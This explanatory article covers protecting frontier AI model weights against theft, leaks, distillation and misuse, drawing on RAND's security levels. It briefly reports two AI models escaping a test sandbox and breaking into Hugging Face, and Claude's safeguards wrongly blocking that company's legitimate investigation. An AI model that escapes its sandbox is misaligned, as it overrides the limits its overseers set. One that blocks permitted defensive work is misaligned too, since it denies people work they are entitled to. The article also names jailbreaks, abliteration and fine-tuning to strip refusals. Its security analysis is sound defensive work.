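# Security against the theft and misuse of frontier AI models

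## What is being protected, and from what

Security for frontier AI models means keeping the most capable AI systems away from people who would steal, copy or abuse them. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, develop several of the best known. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, encryption, guarded data centres and staff training, but the thing being protected is unusual. A frontier model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model for any purpose. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard that file. A study by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, adds a public reason. It says future models may pose risks to national security, in which case one company's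 lapse could harm people who never bought its product.

### The weights and what they cost

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, this first stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. The weights hold what the model has learned, including subjects such as French and chemistry that no engineer wrote into it by hand.

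A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabyte range. A consumer hard drive can hold that much, but producing the weights is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) gives a figure of billions for the most powerful models, presumably because it counts data centres and specialist staff as well as a single training run.

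Someone who wants the same model without the weights file must gather the data, work out the methods and obtain the chips to train it. A thief who has the file needs only two other things, according to RAND. One is the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which a specialist might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

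The size of the weights also helps the defender. Copying several terabytes out of a network creates unusually heavy traffic, which a security team can watch for or cap. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. RAND therefore concentrated on the weights as the most valuable asset and the most practical to defend.

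### Where the copies sit

The file is useful only while it runs, so a developer can't simply lock it away. RAND lists five environments in which the developer has to protect it: training, research, internal use, public-facing services and customers' premises.

Training takes place on a large cluster of chips, where the weights change constantly. Researchers then experiment on the trained model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, and this can require closer access to the weights than other uses do. The company's own staff also use the model in their daily work. Customers send questions over the internet through a public interface, and the developer's servers return answers. The weights stay on those servers, but the servers must be online at all hours, so the developer can't use the simplest protection, disconnecting them from outside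 networks. RAND also includes in this kind of access the services that let customers fine-tune a model or see token likelihoods, the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. An outsider can learn more from either service than from plain answers.

In the last environment, a copy of the weights is kept on a customer's premises. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Few customers can take such precautions. Once the weights are on a customer's machines, the developer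 depends on that customer's staff, physical security and suppliers.

### Theft of the weights

Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a protected system without permission. For example, an intruder on a company's servers exfiltrates the weight file by sending it to a disk elsewhere. The two best-known losses of a leading model's weights were leaks, and neither account describes a break-in.

Meta released a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. The next month, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The weights then spread through torrents, which let users share pieces of a file directly with one another. CyberScoop noted that a request to add the torrent link had appeared on Meta's own code page. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) cites Vice's description of this as the first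 public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would continue with open research despite the leak.

The second leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. A user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, and other users noticed that it took prompts in Mistral's format and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a quantised version, with its numbers shortened so that the model runs on weaker computers, and it carried a watermark, which did not stop the copying. Mensch commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaker was close to an insider, meaning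 an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses legitimate access. This person worked for a customer, but the defender faces the same problem because the access was genuine.

According to RAND, these episodes include at least one case, and arguably two, in which a top model of its time leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two findings are consistent if a leak by someone authorized to have the file doesn't count as theft. The lack of publicly documented thefts may not mean that none have happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

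Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for other firms, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was using its internal credentials, but at first saw no sign of access to customers' models or data. On 24 October, intruders exploited a security failure at its cloud supplier, got into its development machines and ran their own jobs there. On 10 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company confirmed that unauthorised parties had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights. Access stops short of exfiltration, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The route still matters, because the intruders reached customers' assets through the cloud supplier of the company hosting their models.

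More skilled intruders may be able to break in without anyone's credentials by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so even fully updated systems are vulnerable. Defenders also look for zero-days. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built to find them, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one.

A thief who has a model's weights can get around its safeguards against misuse. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check the accounts that use it. The filters and account checks are separate systems that the developer runs, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The refusal training is stored in the weights, but the thief can undo it with a modest amount of further training on harmful examples.

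The same exposure exists by design in open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove the safeguards on such models, so the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, goes a little too far in calling them "effectively meaningless". Bengio and colleagues also say that developers can make protection harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In one result they cite, this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

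Developers release open weights for good reasons, including cheaper access, outside scrutiny and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Once the weights are public, guarding any particular copy is pointless, so RAND excludes such models from its study. Theft takes the decision about release away from the developer, and no one can recall the stolen copies. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief, unlike a legitimate company, has no reputation, customers or legal standing to lose.

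### Copied methods and copied behaviour

A rival can gain much of a model's value without stealing its weights. One way is to take know-how, such as source code, architecture and methods that make training cheaper. In September 2026 somebody offered Mistral source code for sale. The company denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the material on offer looked much like material from a leak in May. A buyer of code still has to pay for the chips and the training run, so the loss is smaller than a loss of weights. But it may last longer, because a good method can be used in every later model too.

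The other way is to copy what the model does. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is legitimate and common. Bengio and colleagues describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the outputs of its own R1 model to improve others, in one case with fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting earlier training. Distillation becomes a security problem when the teacher belongs to someone else, who sells its answers but never agreed to let buyers copy its abilities. The copier then controls a separate model, whose only refusals are those the copier chose to train in and any it learned from the teacher's answers.

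### Harmful use by people with ordinary access

The third kind of loss can occur without any secret leaving the company. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims, and had used the model to help choose which data to take and what ransom to demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* lists two further cases from the same disclosure. North Koreans used Claude to fraudulently obtain remote jobs at American technology firms, and a criminal with little technical skill used it to build ransomware, then sold the ransomware as a service.

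Here every safeguard is still in place, and the developer can see what happened. CBS News notes that Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, and has used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. But users still find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that attackers still succeeded at a high rate, even though developers had made it harder. Some abusers are also not customers. The Fireworks intrusion appears to be a case of "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell access to models through other people's accounts. 林 cites research by Google's threat analysts that put the fraudulent charges at up to $100,000 in a day. The developer's filters still run in such a case, but its account checks identify the victim instead of the abuser.

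Developers test their safeguards with red teams, which are groups of people or models that attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025, and Anthropic's testers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan attacks. Tests of hacking ability usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from one during a test and broke into Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*.

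The table sets out what remains of the developer's safeguards after each loss.

| Loss | Refusal training | Filters and account checks | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Comes with the file, but the thief can train it away | Stay behind | Nothing to the stolen copy |
| Theft of code or methods | Absent unless the thief adds it | Absent from whatever the thief builds | Protect later work |
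| Copying through distillation | Carries over only in part, if at all | May catch the copying while it goes on, but have no hold on the copy | Close the copier's accounts |
| Harmful use through an account | Works unless the user gets round it | Work, though a hijacked account misleads the checks | Ban the user and improve the safeguards |

### A short chronology

- In March 2023 LLaMA's weights became public, within weeks of their release to approved researchers.
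- In September and December 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, which tie the protections around a model to the risks it poses.
- In January 2024 the Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mensch confirmed the leak within days.
- On 30 May 2024 RAND (2024) released its study, with five levels of security for model weights, and it followed this in August 2026 with RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a list of 262 controls for the middle level.
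- In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability.
- On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

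## Deciding whether protection is worth its cost

Guarding a model costs money and slows down the people who work on it, so a developer or a government has to decide how much protection is worthwhile. The benefit is hard to see because a theft that never happens leaves no record. The decision depends on what a thief could do with the stolen model and how soon anyone could download an equally good one for free.

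### The case for spending

A thief can easily remove a stolen model's safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that bad actors can "trivially subvert" the safeguards on open-weight models. One popular method is abliteration, which disables the internal mechanism that makes a model refuse requests. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models.

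The thief also avoids almost all the cost of building the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, a job it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Not every thief could run a leading model, though. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and one common way of running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An amateur would have to rent those chips, while a large company or a government probably has them already.

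Theft also shortens the time a leading developer can spend on caution. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similar abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in its first month would have eliminated most of the defenders' head start.

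Developers behind the leader also use such margins. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If a developer learns that a rival has its best model, it has less reason to wait, and a government may press it to go faster. This argument that theft speeds up a race is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how people would react. A thief who was content to copy might put less effort into building its own models.

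Finally, a promise not to deploy a dangerous model, or a law against deploying it, covers only the copies that the developer controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block a model that outside testers find too dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also asks for a duty on developers to protect their weights. The first proposal needs the second because somebody could still steal a blocked model from the server that stores it.

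### A lead of a few months

Protecting a model from theft matters only while it is better than what the thief could get for free. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so critics say that protection only briefly delays thieves from getting similar capabilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a benchmark index to when the open model's weights were released. Flagship open models released since 2024 mostly trailed by two to six months. Others have measured the gap differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers CAISI's test of a DeepSeek model.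 Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Months behind at release | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 | CAISI |
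| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Amazon Ergo | Benchmark index | Nearly 6 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Benchmark index | About 3 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Benchmark index | About 2 | Raschka |
| Open models as a group | Length of task | 4.4 (a fitted trend) | Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware |

On hacking, the gap has shrunk. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

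GLM-5.2 is good evidence for the critics' point, because an attacker who wants a capable and compliant model can download it. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested it on hacking and biology, and found that it trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by a few months. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When CAISI sent it 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, it did refuse most of them, even with a public jailbreak added. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) with no malicious purpose stated, so an attacker can avoid refusals by leaving out the motive.

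People made bolder claims about Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap with US models had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

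In hacking tests, K3 trailed the leading American models by more than headlines suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the tests, which the British and American institutes ran jointly. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside Chrome. The best models used about 20 of them to gain full control over what the target machine ran, but K3 didn't manage this with any of them.

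So a lead that averages a few months can be much larger on the ability that matters most to an attacker. The published gaps also understate what a thief could gain because they start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief inside the network could take a model before its release. The gap also depends partly on security, since distillation from closed models helps followers keep up.

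The objection still has force. If open models trail by three months, protecting one model's weights delays free access to the same general level of ability by at most three months. AISI rightly calls this gap preparation time for defenders, since the delay is far more valuable if people use it to patch software than if they do nothing.

### Whether defenders need open models

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). CBS News counted more than 70 signatories. By 2 August there were 235, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

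The signatories accept that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. For example, Hugging Face used AI to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its servers. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

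Amodei replied a few days later on Anthropic's website, agreeing with much of the letter and opposing a ban on open models. The disagreement was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as the example. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software is easier to defend because developers can release a fix within days, although many users install it late or never.

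Neither side has settled that question, but developers can decide whether to guard weights without an answer. The letter is about models that developers publish on purpose. A theft gives the model to the thief and gives hospitals and software makers nothing new. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their strongest models closed, so they evidently see no contradiction. The signatories' warning that intruders can breach closed models is a good reason to guard them.

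The Hugging Face case does show a drawback of closed models with blunt safeguards. The remedy would be better access for defenders or a deliberate open release, and a developer can choose either while still keeping thieves out.

### Power, outside scrutiny and slower research

The signatories also worry, more fundamentally, that if only a few companies hold the most capable models, each company becomes a single point of failure, and its models may go wrong in ways that outsiders can't detect. Amodei shares part of this fear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that fast progress could let "a range of dangerous actors" seize power by surprise, and mentions governments that might use automated weapons against their own citizens. Strong security for model weights would protect such a government as much as anyone else.

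The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a related complaint about Anthropic. It argues that because Anthropic sells to the American government and military, the company's objection must be to the wrong state having the capability. The firm allows that this objection may be sound American policy but says it isn't a safety argument. The complaint is fair, though limited. A reader in a third country who trusts neither the American nor the Chinese government would put a lower value on protecting an American lead.

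Yet theft is a poor way to reduce the concentration of power. A state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, which adds another powerful holder without adding public oversight, and voters, courts and smaller companies gain nothing. Laws on testing and using the model directly address concerns about what a developer or its government might do.

Outsiders don't always need the weights to scrutinize a model either. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services, with the filters around the models switched off to measure their full ability. But such tests depend on the developer's cooperation, and AISI points out that some safety work requires the weights, including part of what its own Model Transparency team does.

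Security also slows a developer's own researchers, who have to study a model's internal workings, alter it and run it again. Each approval or isolated machine adds delay. They can do some of this work on open-weight models, but not when the behaviour they want to study appears only in the newest closed model. Decisions about security should take this delay into account as well as the money spent, particularly if it affects the people who are trying to make the model safe.

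### The lack of a confirmed theft

There have been leaks and intrusions, but no one has confirmed a large theft of a leading model's weights. A sceptic may therefore ask why anyone should spend heavily to prevent one.

Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. With model weights, acting too early is easier to undo than acting too late, because a company can cut an oversized security budget the next year but can't get back a stolen file. This favours acting early on cheap measures, though it doesn't justify every expensive one.

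The absence of reported thefts is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have deployed 15 leading models and nobody has reported a theft. If every theft would become public, a 30% chance of theft for each model would be hard to believe, because it would produce no reports only about one time in 200. If only half of thefts would become public, the same 30% chance would produce no reports about 9% of the time, which is unlikely but too common to rule out. The record is therefore less reassuring the more often thefts stay secret, and state operations often do.

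### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how to weigh the cost of protection against the lead and the chance of theft.

Suppose a model leads its open-weight rivals by 6 months, and any theft would happen one month into that lead. The thief could then run the model without safeguards for 5 months before anyone could download an equally capable one. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, it reduces the expected exposure by 0.2 × 5 months, or 1 month.

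Comparing that with the cost of security requires a dollar value for a month of exposure. If the security costs $20 million and avoiding a month of exposure is worth $50 million, the spending breaks even when it avoids 0.4 expected months. The table gives the expected months of exposure avoided for different leads and three possible reductions in the chance of theft.

| Lead over open-weight rivals | From 30% to 10% | From 30% to 20% | From 10% to 5% |
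|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 months | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

With the largest reduction in risk, the investment is worth its cost only if the lead is at least 3 months. The lead must be at least 5 months if security only lowers the risk to 20%, and at least 9 months if the developer starts with a 10% risk and halves it. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Leads of that length would justify the spending for most of the entries in the table, but a lead of two months, which is what the closed leader had over Kimi K3.1 Pro when Kimi's weights came out, would not justify it for any of them.

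The date of the theft matters as much as the lead. If the thief succeeds at month 4 of a 6-month lead, only 2 months are left to lose, and the largest reduction in the probability of theft just breaks even. Security that only slows an intruder down therefore has some value. If the probability of theft stays at 30% but the intruder needs until month 4 instead of month 1, the delay avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months, nearly as much as cutting the probability to 10%.

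Security bought for one model, such as a guarded data centre or a well-designed access system, will also protect the next. If the same $20 million covers two models in succession, the cost per model is only $10 million, and the break-even lead for the largest reduction drops from 3 months to 2. This is probably the best answer to the claim that protection is short-lived, because although each lead expires, a developer that keeps releasing leading models will have new leads to protect.

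### What the example leaves open

The example measures the lead against open-weight models. That suits a criminal gang, which has no model of its own and relies on what it can download. For a state with strong developers at home, the right comparison is the best model those developers have, including any they keep private. The state may gain less from a theft at first, but the gain could last longer because its engineers could use the stolen model to build their own next one. The exposure then wouldn't end when an open-weight model caught up. In the reply to the letter, Amodei ranks authoritarian governments with superior models as a graver danger than misuse by criminals, and considers it irrelevant whether those governments' models are open.

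The value of protection also depends on the leader being more careful than the thief. If the developer's own safeguards stop only half of the harmful use, a month of theft adds only half as much harm as the price in the example implies. Criminals already sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models, but this was Anthropic's own test of a competitor's model against its own.

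The example also holds the dollar value of avoiding a month constant. The blogger thezvi remarks that the gap now covers fewer months but that "the months are denser", meaning that each one contains more progress. If avoiding a month is worth $200 million, the largest reduction in risk is worth its cost at any lead above a month and a half. At $10 million a month, it is worth its cost only at leads above 11 months.

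Harm may not rise smoothly with ability either. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7 of 10. An attacker who can tolerate failures could make up much of that difference by trying ten times, at least on a network that, like the simulated one, nobody is monitoring for intruders. Repetition is less promising on the Chrome flaws, where K3 never gained full control. A stolen leading model would give the attacker an ability there that K3 showed no sign of having. A month of lead matters most when it includes a harmful ability that open models lack, and little when open models can already do what the attacker wants.

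The amount worth spending on protection also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that considers only its own lost sales and reputation might value each month of lead at $10 million. It would then turn down the $20 million investment on the original figures of a 6-month lead and a cut from 30% to 10%. A government that included the harm to banks and hospitals might value each month at $50 million and want the investment made. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from this advice.

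## Choosing which attackers to plan for

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out before it can choose security measures. Measures that stop an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service, and the stronger ones that might work can make ordinary research very slow. To help with this choice, RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it.

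### Five classes of attack

The classes describe operations, so one organization can appear in several. A state might put a thousand people on one target and a small team on another. An experienced hacker who uses the same attack on random companies counts as an amateur. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reprints the definitions and applies the same scale to the theft of research methods.

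| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable professional with their own tools, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals |
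| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less skill but real access | SL3 likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
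| OC5 | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Someone could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of these |

The promises get weaker towards the bottom, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The budget also rises unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A developer that fears a $50 million operation is therefore planning for an attacker above OC4 but well below OC5.

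RAND puts a ransomware gang and a resentful researcher in the same class, OC3, because it judges that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The two defences only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both. SL2 leaves out insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company that stops at SL2 is in effect trusting all its employees.

RAND defines each security level by the result it should achieve. It also lists the minimum measures a system would need at each level, from password rules at the lowest to completely isolated networks at the highest. RAND offers these lists as guidance and does not say which level a particular model should have.

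### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

An attack vector is a technique that helps a thief steal the weights. A serious operation usually combines several. For example, the thief might trick an employee out of a password, use it to reach a server, and then exploit a flaw there to copy the weights. RAND lists 38 vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Attack vectors | A real case |
|---|---|---|
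| Running unauthorized code | Flaws in software that nobody updated; known flaws without a full fix; single zero-days; zero-days in bulk | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
| Abusing real logins | Tricking staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords or keys; widening access already gained | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber by deceiving staff, even past a second login check |
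| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; software flaws; theft of secrets that a whole system relies on | One exposed decryption key ruined the copy protection on DVDs |
| Going round the main defences | Wrong settings; less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick of security plans in the street |
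| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; sabotage of their supply; prompts that make a model run code; working out weights from answers; distillation | Researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Crossing into isolated networks; reading leaked signals such as sound or power use; wiretaps | The CIA listened to an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine from the office below |
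| Physical access | Reaching the machines; planting USB devices; reaching devices elsewhere; defeating locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | Criminals posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| Suppliers | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors who hold data | Hackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
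| Human intelligence | Bribes and persuasion; extortion; planting a job candidate; leverage over the company; access that its leaders approve | Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow and said he did it for money |

Most of these techniques are ordinary, and some are cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180, so an OC1 budget would buy five. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a researcher has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, encrypting the main copy won't stop an attacker from stealing them.

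RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for at least one of the two state classes. A company that plans only for criminals and insiders need not defend against those eight. Because the levels are cumulative, its work against criminals also counts towards a defence against states.

### How RAND scored the attackers

RAND searched academic, commercial, government and press sources and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight in security and six in other senior jobs. Six were government national security staff, six came from the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. Only two specialized in insider threats.

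The researchers listed a technique if they found a real attack that had used it. They also included techniques that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

The experts then estimated how feasible each technique was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them draft scores, collected their objections and brought them together in workshops. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. According to RAND's press release, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

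Success here means real progress towards the weights, and a thief may need to succeed several times. Suppose a theft takes three steps, and the chance of success at each is independent of the others. An attacker with an 80% chance at each step would complete all three about 51% of the time, while one with a 20% chance would do so less than 1% of the time. A moderate gap between two classes of attacker on one technique can therefore become much larger over a whole operation.

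The scores also reflect how willing attackers are to try. If an attacker could break in but would find it too costly or risky, the score is lower. A score can therefore rise because the model has become more valuable, even if no attacker has become more skilled.

### One attempt and many attempts

Broadly, RAND places a defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the technique it blocks. If a score of 1 means less than a 20% chance of success, as the press release suggests, a company could meet SL1 and still leave amateurs a 15% chance of succeeding with some technique. That risk might be tolerable if one amateur tried, but not if hundreds did.

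If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That chance is about 40% at 5% per attempt and about 10% at 1%. RAND cautions that many attempts raise the overall chance of success above the score for one attempt.

But real attempts on one company are rarely independent, because they face the same defences. If one company in five has a flaw that any attacker can exploit, and the others are safe, one attempt on a randomly chosen company has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on that company succeeds is also 20%. If instead two companies in five have the flaw, and each attempt on them works half the time, the chance is still 20% for one attempt but almost 40% for ten.

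Both sides also learn from each attempt. A defender who notices the second attempt may fix the weakness before the third, and an attacker who fails may return better informed. The true chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds could be anywhere from 20% or less to above 89%, depending on who learns faster. A developer can learn faster by investigating failed attacks instead of only counting them.

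### How far to trust the scores

RAND set the final scores at what it calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than calculating averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore mean that experts agreed with it or that few of them looked at it closely.

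The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and the use of zero-days in bulk. They did agree that insiders are a significant risk, so the disagreement over human intelligence is no reason to delay work on insider threats.

The experts disagreed sharply about defending against states. Some thought that the measures in SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. A developer can stop at SL3 if the first group is right, but money spent trying to reach SL5 is largely wasted if the second is. Published evidence can't easily settle this because so much of what states do stays secret. For example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read secrets from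 dozens of countries. RAND warns that its scores may understate the threat because of this secrecy.

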